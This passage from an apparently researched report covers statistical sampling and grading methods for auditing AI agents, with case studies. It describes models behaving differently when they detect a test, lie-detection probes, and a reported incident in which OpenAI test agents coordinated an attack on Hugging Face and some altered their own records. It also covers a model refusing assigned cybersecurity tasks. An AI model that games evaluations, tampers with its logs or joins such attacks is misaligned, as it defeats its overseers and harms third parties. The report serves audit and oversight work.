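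The figure of 169 can be checked with simple arithmetic. If the model had an 8.8 per cent chance of success at every milestone, the probability of it failing 40 times out of 40 would be 2.5 per cent, the accepted risk. Its chance of four successes in a row would be 0.088 to the fourth power, or about 6 in 100,000. A run of four can end in 166 places within 169 attempts, and 166 times that chance is just under 1 per cent.

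These numbers hold only if the agent has to pass every milestone in order, with no alternative route, and every attempt counts towards the limit. The agent's chance of passing a milestone must also never be higher than it was in the audit, whatever has happened before. An agent could break this condition by learning from its failures or by arriving at a milestone better prepared than the evaluators' starting point. The audit doesn't test this condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone-based estimates were sometimes lower than the success rate on the full task.

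The condition holding on average isn't enough. Suppose an agent finds a working approach in 1 per cent of its campaigns and then passes every milestone, but otherwise passes none. Its average chance of passing a given milestone from a fresh start is 1 per cent. Multiplying the chances for two milestones gives an estimate that it will pass both in one campaign in 10,000, but it actually passes both in one in 100.

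The number of clean runs an auditor needs depends heavily on whether failure erases the agent's progress. To support a claim that the risk of completion is below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, the auditor needs about 1,200 clean runs if failure erases progress and about 16 million if it doesn't. Before planning the tests, the auditor should find out whether the agent can keep files or notes between attempts. If the agent can save its progress at some milestones but not others, most of the runs should go to the longest stretches between saves, because with enough attempts the agent will almost certainly get through the short ones.

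Sampling single sessions can also miss a harmful project spread over twelve sessions, because each session may follow the rules. An auditor worried about such projects has to sample users or projects instead.

### Estimating rates too low to count

Several new methods make failures more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They build a less safe version of a model, draw answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the less safe version. A harmful answer that the original was a thousand times less likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched direct counts with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and the method could estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the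 same correction but changes the inputs instead of the model, learning which inputs tend to cause failures and drawing more of them.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) extrapolate, starting with two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after.

1. *Amplify.* They reverse the change that training made to the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word), by an adjustable amount. On their scale, the trained model is at −1 and the earlier one at 0, and failures become more common at higher numbers.
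2. *Locate.* They look for a point where failures should be common but the failure rate has not yet begun to level off. This step uses only the token probabilities, so nobody has to grade any answers.
3. *Estimate.* They grade 1,024 answers at that point. The failures give the failure rate there and, through their token probabilities, how steeply it is changing. A straight line on a logarithmic scale then leads back to the trained model.

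The last step amounts to:

rate in the trained model = rate at the chosen point × e^(−slope × distance)

In the main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through timing. At 4.5 on the scale, 124 of the 1,024 answers (12 per cent) failed. The trained model is 5.5 steps away from that point. The estimated rate would be about 0.003 per cent if the slope were 1.5, and three times as high if it were 1.3, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot.

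Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three, which is impressive for rates as low as a few in 100,000. But two of the four misses were among only 12 estimates for longer pieces of code. One was five times too high. The other was for a failure that occurred in about 8 of every 100,000 answers, and it was 12 per cent of the direct count, so an auditor relying on it would have thought the failure about eight times rarer than it was.

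The researchers also calculate an importance-sampling estimate from the same answers as a cross-check. It would not have exposed that error, because it was even lower, at 4 per cent of the direct count. For another failure, which the amplified model almost never wrote in the same form, importance sampling gave 1.3 per cent of the direct count, while the straight-line estimate was only 31 per cent too high.

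ALE could help auditors compare training methods or decide where to run direct tests. It does not give an upper deviation limit as a random sample does, because its estimate assumes the line stays straight all the way to the trained model, and grading more answers at the chosen point can't confirm that. The researchers have tested it only on one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code. An auditor would also need the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which a company may not want to share.

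An auditor who can only send prompts has fewer options. One is the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe answers, generates variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needs a severity score with many grades, such as the length of an answer, one of the two scores used in the paper. There is no obvious scale for whether an agent opened a password file. The prompts are also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues say their results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

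Excluding sessions in which a failure is impossible may be more practical. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, do this for ordinary programs by proving that some inputs can't cause a failure and sampling only from the rest. Such a proof would be very hard for a language model but might be feasible for the software around it.

Suppose the agent had no file access in 900,000 of the million sessions, and the auditor has verified that the permission system enforced this. If 299 random sessions from the other 100,000 are all clean, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the 100,000 contain a forbidden file access, which is less than 0.1 per cent of all sessions. To show the same with a random sample of the whole log, the auditor would need 2,995 sessions, all of them clean.

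### Systems that behave differently when tested

A sample can predict future failures only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can influence an AI system but leaves it alone until an auditor has approved it. The auditor then sees the same evidence as for a system that nobody is attacking, and can't tell the two apart by using a larger sample or a stricter test. An auditor who approves most safe systems will therefore approve most of the attacked ones too. If nobody checks the system after approval, the expected number of extra failures grows in proportion to how long it runs.

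Singh's result is about an outside attacker, but the reasoning also applies to a model that detects a test, or to users who are more careful during an audit. If a model detects once that it is being tested and this changes its behaviour throughout, thousands of clean tests may mostly reflect that one detection. The correlation between tests, as used in the design effect, is then close to 1.

There is evidence that models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models showed more covert misbehaviour when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less when they added such reasoning. The usual size of the effect is unclear, and Knecht and colleagues (2026) argue that it is limited.

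More realistic tests should help, but only to a degree, because many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model could reasonably suspect a test just from being given such a task. Auditors can also compare how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real use, as the developers did in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A large difference is a warning sign, but finding none is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

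Singh's argument doesn't undermine conclusions about the period the auditor examined. An auditor who draws 773 random sessions from last quarter's log can still state an upper limit for that quarter, even if the agent was adapting to its surroundings, because the agent couldn't have adapted to a random choice made afterwards. The log has to be complete and accurate, and the graders have to recognise the deviations. To extend the limit to next quarter, the auditor must assume that nothing important will change.

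Continued monitoring can replace part of that assumption if someone has the power to stop the system. Singh describes a monitor that updates its evidence after every task and permanently stops the system once failures are too frequent compared with an agreed reference rate. The number of failures above that rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, even if an attacker can see the monitor's calculations. For a million tasks, a reference rate of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of stopping an acceptable system, Singh's formula allows at most about 4,600 failures beyond the 10,000 implied by the reference rate.

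Singh tried the monitor in 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each. It reduced the average number of violations from 12.0 to 3.8, partly because it stopped the work early, and the agents carried out only about 12 tasks on average. It stopped none of the 48 comparison runs, which had no active attack. The guarantee requires trustworthy judgments of every outcome, which are much harder to get for a million real sessions than for a simulation. The monitor also can't protect against a failure that must not happen even once, because it may allow thousands of deviations.

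Financial auditors might reply that they have always dealt with concealment and still find samples useful, but they treat concealment as a separate problem. PCAOB's *AS 2401* distinguishes fraud from error by intent, and warns that procedures that work for errors "may be ineffective for detecting fraud". Employees may forge documents or agree on a false explanation, so even a properly conducted audit can miss fraud. The standard suggests responses such as unannounced visits, surprise cash counts and questions to major customers and suppliers. Auditors must also make some procedures unpredictable, according to PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*. International standards also cover fraud separately, in ISA 240. IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a revision of that standard for financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

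AI auditors can keep using random samples to measure ordinary failures and look for concealment separately, for example by choosing dates and tasks without notice, or by comparing the company's logs with records that customers and tool providers hold. They will probably find concealment harder to detect than financial auditors do. Financial fraud often leaves traces at banks and customers, and an auditor can question employees who have something to lose. A model that behaves well whenever a situation resembles a test may leave no such traces, and its own account of its behaviour is weak evidence. An auditor who uses a sample to predict future behaviour should therefore say that the prediction assumes no concealment, and describe what else they did to check that assumption.

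## Experiments on what auditors select and how reliably it is read

The sample sizes in the previous sections come from probability theory and assume that the auditor draws items at random and reads each one correctly. Experiments suggest that people are bad at drawing items at random and that neither people nor models are especially good at reading them correctly. A recent experiment also tested how much a larger sample helps an auditor compared with better access to the model.

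### Access, queries and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three things an auditor might ask for: access to the model, the amount of data, and computing power. Access ranged from the model's answers alone, to the probabilities behind them, to its hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between input and output). Computing power meant the size of the *probe*, a small neural network they trained to play the auditor. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

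| Task | Models audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the typical error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Sampling theory would predict this, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs and the main source of error is averaging too few of them. If predictions are yes or no and equally common, the simple difference between the two groups' averages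 has a standard error of about 50 percentage points with four queries and 10 points with 100.

In the second task, the developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it had. It improved when given access to more of the model's workings, though extra data added little beyond about 100 queries per model. Goyal and colleagues deliberately chose substitutes that were hard to spot, but the result still suggests that auditors who depend on outputs the company supplies may not get better at detecting substitutions by collecting more plausible outputs.

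The third task used transcripts from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a separate instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Its score was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

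| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, the probe scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. But results varied widely between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and on Mistral more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

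An AUROC is hard for auditors to interpret because it doesn't include a threshold for flagging. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 80 per cent of lies will wrongly flag about 17 per cent of honest replies at an AUROC of 0.90, 13 per cent at 0.92 and 2 per cent at 0.98. When lies are rare, even the 2 per cent rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

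The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.67 that catches 80 per cent of lies will also flag 59 per cent of honest replies. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on lies in which a model under pressure picked a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions.

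More training data sometimes made the probe worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. When it had access to hidden layers, its score on those lies fell by about 0.02 on average with the largest training sets, and the decline began after roughly 560 transcripts. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe was learning features specific to the lies it was trained on, perhaps traces of the instruction to deceive. The training transcripts also came from only about 315 statements, so 3,000 transcripts contained far less variety than 3,000 separate statements would.

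The 3,000 transcripts in the lying experiment were used to train the detector, so that figure doesn't tell an auditor how many sessions to run the detector on to estimate how often a model lies. The experiment does show that nobody can set a sample size without knowing the task and the access. A rule requiring 3,000 queries would provide more than enough data to measure a fairness gap but would be useless for catching substituted answers from outputs alone. Goyal and colleagues therefore want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. The exact trade-offs among these probably won't carry over to frontier systems, since two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs.

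### Asking the same question again

Auditors also have to decide whether to use their queries on new prompts or on repeating old ones. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. The first round followed ordinary practice, with three answers per prompt at temperature 0, the least random setting. For 81.7 per cent of prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers failed.

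The second round drew 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Prompts that had looked safe often produced some failures, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 answers. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores, and some models changed places in the ranking.

Three answers would be expected to miss so much, because a prompt that fails 5 per cent of the time will give three clean answers in a row about 86 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, three clean answers rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent, while twenty rule out rates above 14 per cent.

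Shallow testing systematically underestimates the number of prompts that can fail, but not the average failure rate. If the answers to a prompt are independent, the first is as likely to fail as the hundredth, so asking each prompt once gives an unbiased estimate of the average. Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing systematically underestimates the risk therefore holds only for the number of prompts that can fail.

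Asking each prompt once is also the better use of a fixed budget for estimating an average, as long as the auditor has enough prompts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect makes 1,000 answers (20 to each of 50 prompts) equivalent to about 149 independent ones. Repeating a prompt makes sense when the auditor cares about that particular prompt, such as one that got round the safeguards before an update, or when users can retry until the model complies.

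In a preliminary test of one small model, the failure rate also rose with temperature, from 5.5 per cent at temperature 0 to 7.6 per cent at temperature 1, so auditors should test at the temperature customers use. However, Broadwater reports no check of the grader. If the grader wrongly flagged 2 per cent of safe answers, about a third of the failures at temperature 0 would be false alarms.

### Picking "at random" by hand

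ISA 530 accepts haphazard selection, but statisticians have doubted since the 1950s that people can pick items by hand without favouring some kinds. Some experts recommended compensating with samples up to twice as large. *The effectiveness of increasing sample size* (Hall, Herron and colleagues, 2001) tested that advice.

*Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001) is the researchers' own summary of an experiment in which 142 accounting students picked haphazard samples from two simulated populations, one of items in inventory bins and one of vouchers. It reports that the size and location of items influenced which ones the students picked. Larger samples reduced the overrepresentation of some items by a statistically significant but minor amount in one population, and did not change it significantly in the other.

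The students were choosing physical items, but an auditor of AI transcripts would be choosing from a list. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013), a later work by Hall and colleagues, summarises three experiments in which people picked entries from accounting lists. In all three, the samples differed from random ones. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people try to save effort, try to make the sample look varied, and are drawn to entries that catch the eye.

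All three could easily affect a reviewer scrolling through a log of agent sessions. The reviewer may avoid a session with 500 messages, skip one that resembles the last, and click on one with an unusual title. The first habit is probably the most harmful, because longer sessions give the agent more chances to overstep.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half the sessions are short and have a deviation rate of 0.2 per cent, while the other half are long and have a rate of 1.8 per cent, so the overall rate is 1 per cent. A reviewer who is twice as likely to pick a short session will get an estimate of about 0.73 per cent on average, and doubling the sample won't change that average. Under the plan of 299 sessions with no deviations allowed, this reviewer has an 11 per cent chance of passing the agent, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

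Gilbertson and Herron, in the *Journal of Applied Business Research*, cite a survey of practitioners in which 85 per cent of recent audit samples were nonstatistical. AI auditors who want to estimate a rate have no good reason to pick transcripts by hand when a computer can draw them.

### How often graders agree

A random sample is of limited use if the grader misreads it. Two studies compared a model's judgments with people's, and people's judgments with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 model responses for a specified rule violation. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled errors in the recorded runs of AI agents on reasoning tasks, using 17 error types. The model grader in *AlphaDiana* was GPT-5.6 Sol.

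| Study | Two people agreed | Model and person agreed |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) |
| *AlphaDiana* | 86.8% (kappa 0.47) | 88.0% (kappa 0.54) |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two studies have similar percentages but different kappas because most labels in *AlphaDiana* were "no error". Two people labelling at random with the same frequencies would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time.

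Percentage agreement is close to meaningless when failures are rare. If 1 per cent of sessions contain deviations, a grader that passes every session will agree with a perfect grader 99 per cent of the time. Auditors should instead report what share of deviations the grader catches and what share of good sessions it wrongly flags.

Model graders seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is only limited reassurance, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong or the rule is unclear. Clear questions improve agreement a lot. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts labelled how models respond when a user disagrees with them. The experts agreed on 77.5 per cent of labels overall, but almost perfectly on whether the model had apologised. Where they agreed on which of four things had happened to the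 tested model's original claim, the model grader matched them only 44.9 per cent of the time. This rose to 85.2 per cent after the researchers reduced the four categories to whether the tested model kept or dropped its claim.

Graders can also make mostly one kind of error. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, three of the four model graders missed more violations than they wrongly flagged. The most lenient, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when its prompt contained no examples, and about five when it did. The fourth, ChatGPT, wrongly flagged more than it missed. One grader also tended to refuse to judge responses that contained violations, because of its safety filter. An auditor should treat refused sessions like missing records and count them as deviations until a person has read them.

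Two graders can report nearly the same rate and still disagree about which transcripts failed. In the deception audit by Fogliato and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave compliance rates only two percentage points apart on the same 120 transcripts. Together they flagged 36 transcripts, but they agreed on only ten of those. Opus 4.7 more often flagged small concessions under pressure from the user, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual lapses. Running the GPT-5.5 grader five more times gave compliance rates between 81 and 83 per cent, but this consistency doesn't show which grader was right.

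The amount of evidence the grader requires matters at least as much. Measured compliance was about 80 per cent when Fogliato and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to flag any plausible sign of deception, and above 90 per cent when they told it to flag only unambiguous cases. The transcripts and the definitions of deception were the same both times, so the auditor's plan should state the standard of evidence alongside the definition of a deviation.

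It may also be unwise to let a model grade itself. When the researchers tested three models, the GPT-5.5 grader ranked GPT-5.5 first and the Opus 4.7 grader ranked Opus 4.7 first. The Grok 4.3 grader didn't favour Grok 4.3, and three graders are too few to establish a pattern, but using a grader from a different company is an easy precaution.

### Correcting the rate

An auditor who knows how often the grader errs can correct for it. Let r be the true deviation rate, c the share of deviations the grader catches and f the share of good sessions it wrongly flags. The apparent rate a then has two parts, the real deviations that the grader catches and the false alarms:

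a = r × c + (1 − r) × f

Solving for r gives

r = (a − f) / (c − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It works only if c is larger than f.

Suppose a model grades all one million agent sessions and flags 3 per cent of them. It catches 80 per cent of deviations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good sessions. The true deviation rate is then (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3 per cent. Of the 30,000 flagged sessions, about 10,300 are real deviations and 19,700 are false alarms. The model misses about 2,600 other deviations.

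This grader also can't be used alone on the plan of 773 sessions with three deviations allowed. It would wrongly flag about 15 sessions of a flawless agent, so the agent would almost always fail.

### How many sessions people have to check

The auditor doesn't know c and f, and has to estimate them by having people read some of the graded sessions. At low deviation rates, errors in f matter most. If the grader actually catches 70 per cent of deviations instead of 80, the corrected rate moves only from 1.3 to 1.5 per cent. If it actually flags 1 per cent of good sessions instead of 2, the corrected rate almost doubles, to 2.5 per cent. If it flags 3 per cent, the corrected rate is zero.

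A few hundred double readings are therefore not enough. If an auditor checks 200 good sessions and finds that the grader wrongly flagged four, the estimated false-positive rate f is 2 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. The agent's deviation rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 3 per cent.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. With every session in the log graded, it reduces to

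variance = [r² × c(1 − c)/m_d + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m_g] / (c − f)²

where m_d and m_g are the numbers of deviations and good sessions that people have also read. To know the rate in the example to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs about 1,250 good sessions and 50 deviations. At five minutes each, that is 108 hours of reading. Getting to within half a point takes about 5,000 good sessions.

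The 50 deviations are also hard to find. The auditor can't take them only from the flagged sessions, because the grader caught all of those, and only about one in 380 cleared sessions contains a deviation. The auditor could plant sessions with known deviations, but those may be easier for the grader to catch.

With that much human reading, the auditor can do better than the correction formula. These are approximate margins for three ways of using 1,300 human readings in the example:

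| What people read | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,250 good sessions and 50 deviations, to correct the model's rate | ±1.0 point |
| 1,300 sessions drawn at random, ignoring the model | ±0.6 points |
| 300 flagged and 1,000 cleared sessions, weighted by group size | ±0.35 points |

The third method is ordinary stratification, with sessions grouped by the grader's verdict. People confirm about 34 per cent of the flagged sample and find deviations in about 0.26 per cent of the cleared sample. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the log gives 0.03 × 34 + 0.97 × 0.26, which is again about 1.3 per cent. The auditor does not need to estimate c or f. The margin is rough, because 1,000 cleared sessions will contain only two or three deviations on average, but this looks like the best default for an auditor who can sample from the log and have people read the sample. All three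 margins assume that the human readers judge the sessions correctly.

The correction formula is more useful when somebody has already measured the grader's error rates on a large set of similar items. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays valid even if deviations are more common in that set than among the items being audited, or less common, provided the grader's chance of error depends only on whether an item is really a deviation.

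That condition can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two models answer exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and used other models to grade them. The formula divides by c − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. For the better grader, c − f was 0.64 on one model's mathematics answers and 0.67 on the other's, but 0.18 and 0.53 on their biology answers. Dividing by 0.18 magnifies any error in the estimated rates more than fivefold. In one comparison, applying the error rates estimated for one model to both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was more accurate.

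Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately on each model before applying one model's rates to another. For an AI auditor, that would mean measuring them again for each new version of the same agent. If an update changed the agent's style so that the grader wrongly flagged 3 per cent of good sessions instead of 2, an auditor who kept using the old rates would report that a flawless agent oversteps in 1.3 per cent of its sessions.

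## How AI evaluators have chosen transcripts in published investigations

Published reviews of AI transcripts have strengths and limits similar to those of medical case reports. A case report describes one or a few patients in detail, so it can reveal an unknown side effect but can't show how many patients will suffer from it. To judge a transcript review, a reader needs to know what population the transcripts came from, who selected them and by what rule, and who read them.

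### Refusals in 6,390 cybersecurity runs

In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a review of transcripts from its own tests. It had tested nine models from two developers, which the review calls A and B, on 71 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the model had to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated computer system. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts in total. The population of transcripts is unusually clear because the reviewers had run every test themselves.

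UK AISI began by reading a selection of failed runs from ten tasks. The evaluators noticed that model B4 kept refusing to do the work, often by typing its refusal into the tool for submitting answers. They then measured the length of every transcript. About 30 per cent of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95 per cent of the model's messages in those were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 had called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts, so its score couldn't support a claim about its abilities.

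Reading by hand was likely to catch this fault. If 30 per cent of a model's runs contain a fault, a random sample of ten runs has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that does. If only 1 per cent of runs contain it, the chance is about 10 per cent.

It's less clear how much the refusals lowered B4's score. The 30 per cent is a share of attempts, though UK AISI writes as if the model had left a third of the tasks unattempted, and the score counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. If B4 had always refused the same tasks, it would never have tried about 21 of the 71, but if it had refused at random, the chance of it refusing a given task all ten times would have been about six in a million. There is some sign that the refusals were clustered, because in single attempts at ten tasks that no model solved, B4 hardly used the tools it needed in seven.

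Reading failed runs makes sense for finding out why a model scored too low, but it would miss faults that make a model score too high, such as an answer that is easy to guess. The reviewers made one check for such faults and found no transcript so short that the model must have guessed the answer immediately.

UK AISI also had GPT-4.1 label the messages in 90 failed runs, ten per model, for about £30 per question. At that price, asking one question about all 6,390 transcripts would have cost at most about £2,100, since successful runs were usually shorter. Staff spot-checked the labels, though UK AISI says a statistical check would have been better.

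These scans found almost nothing wrong with B5, one of the two newest models, but a keyword search found a standard refusal phrase in 10 per cent of its transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31 per cent. The results probably don't conflict, because the scans measured the share of messages, and one refusal among 500 messages barely changes that share. Ten transcripts would also contain only about one with the phrase.

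The reviewers say their loose protocol for manual reading is one of the study's limitations, and suggest that a better one could "define a sampling procedure that statistically bounds the prevalence of a feature". For a single model, an auditor could draw 57 of the 710 transcripts at random. If none had the feature, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the 710 did.

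Most of the work would be reading. Many of these transcripts contain more than 10,000 words, which take a person about 40 minutes to read. At that speed, 57 transcripts would take 38 hours, and the same plan for all nine models would take about 340 hours. Keyword searches and length counts are much faster and can cover every run, but somebody has to know what to look for first, and reading a few transcripts by hand is a good way to find out.

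### OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks began communicating through an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains in unusual detail how they got their evidence.

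OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Related activity had begun in May and continued after 13 July, but it was out of scope. The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data and OpenAI's staff retrieved it, in stages:

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI's staff selected them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | By searching for signs of steps in the intrusion |
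| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | As before; OpenAI now explained the method |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 more or less complete runs, overlapping with the earlier set; about 1,300 in total | By searching the test's runs from 7–13 July for any mention of the main message board |

Searching for signs of intrusion was a reasonable way to find attackers, but the resulting 285 transcripts represented other agents poorly. An agent that used the board but declined to join the attack might never have appeared among them. An estimate of how willing agents were to join, based on these transcripts, would therefore probably have been too high.

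The August search didn't depend on whether an agent had joined the attack. It could also be stated in one sentence, so another researcher could question or repeat it. The investigators had proposed something similar. They had asked for broader data during the first visit and received about 200 more transcripts, and on 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for a wider set. METR also offered to use the existing data if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything in the proposal would take substantial extra time. After seeing a draft that described the gaps, OpenAI collected the set of 1,196, which was narrower than the one the investigators had proposed.

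### Tracing 100 messages

The researchers could tell that transcripts were missing because they had a second record to check against. By the end of the first visit, OpenAI had given them a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. During the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one.

Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of them. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. Six out of 15 is consistent with a true share of anywhere from 16 to 68 per cent, but even the top of that range meant that a lot was missing. OpenAI then took a random sample of 2,000 messages and traced 25 per cent of the roughly 300 that were clearly about the attack. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, it estimated that its staff's selection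 covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' messages about the attack, even though they had searched specifically for it.

The researchers repeated the test on the larger set with another 100 random messages. For 93 of them, they found the exact action that produced the message. They traced six more to an agent and could not trace the last one. METR concludes that agents in the larger set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity during the period, and that the transcripts capture slightly over 90 per cent of it.

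The sample alone only just supports the first figure, because one miss in 100 gives an upper limit of 4.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For the second figure, seven misses in 100 give an upper limit of about 13 per cent, so the transcripts could capture as little as 87 per cent of the activity. The researchers also used a separate method, which estimated that agents' transcripts had lost 3 to 4 per cent of the activity when the agents' workspaces reset.

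This check is much like the one ISA 530 requires when auditors gather evidence that a population is complete. It is the closest any of these investigations came to classical attribute sampling, though the researchers used it to test the evidence, not the agents' behaviour. Other auditors could do the same wherever a company keeps two records of the same activity.

The test has some limitations. Because it samples messages, agents that wrote hundreds of them count for much more than agents that wrote two, and it can't detect a missing agent that only read the board. The board's records also leave out messages sent elsewhere, some of which METR found and believes were a small minority. An AI model did the tracing, with instructions to keep trying if it failed, which may have produced a few false matches.

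### What the wider set changed

The researchers substantially rewrote their report after each return visit. At the end of the second, they still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. The larger set let them see which agents had written and read particular messages, so they could sort the messages by project and work out the order of events. They also discovered that a label they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

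A random sample of agents would have been a poor substitute for this. If an auditor has the transcripts of a random 10 per cent of the agents, the sample will include both the sender and the receiver for only about 1 per cent of the messages between two agents. Sampling 30 per cent of the agents raises this to only 9 per cent. To study cooperation, an auditor needs to sample whole groups or, as here, collect nearly everything from one group.

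On the third visit, the researchers also found that agents had altered parts of their own records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such changes. The finding came partly from the wider set of transcripts and partly from a more specific search. An earlier search for deception had missed examples that the researchers found in follow-up work. They then wrote a search for altered records and ran it on every transcript.

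All the successful alterations the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but METR says it can't rule them out. If no other record could establish what had happened in those 96 transcripts, an auditor applying ISA 530 would have to count them all as deviations, which alone would exceed a tolerable rate of 5 per cent.

### Reading millions of words with an unreliable grader

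The earlier example of a million sessions assumed five minutes of reading per session, but many transcripts in the OpenAI investigation were millions of tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of ordinary English, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. People can't practically read 59 transcripts of this length in full, let alone 299, so an auditor would have to sample shorter passages and look up the context of each.

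The researchers instead had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts and pick out passages. They ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one behaviour, and had the model rate every example from 1 to 5 for importance. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the rest. METR estimates that this work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The total is about $300 per transcript and as much as Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire basic audit.

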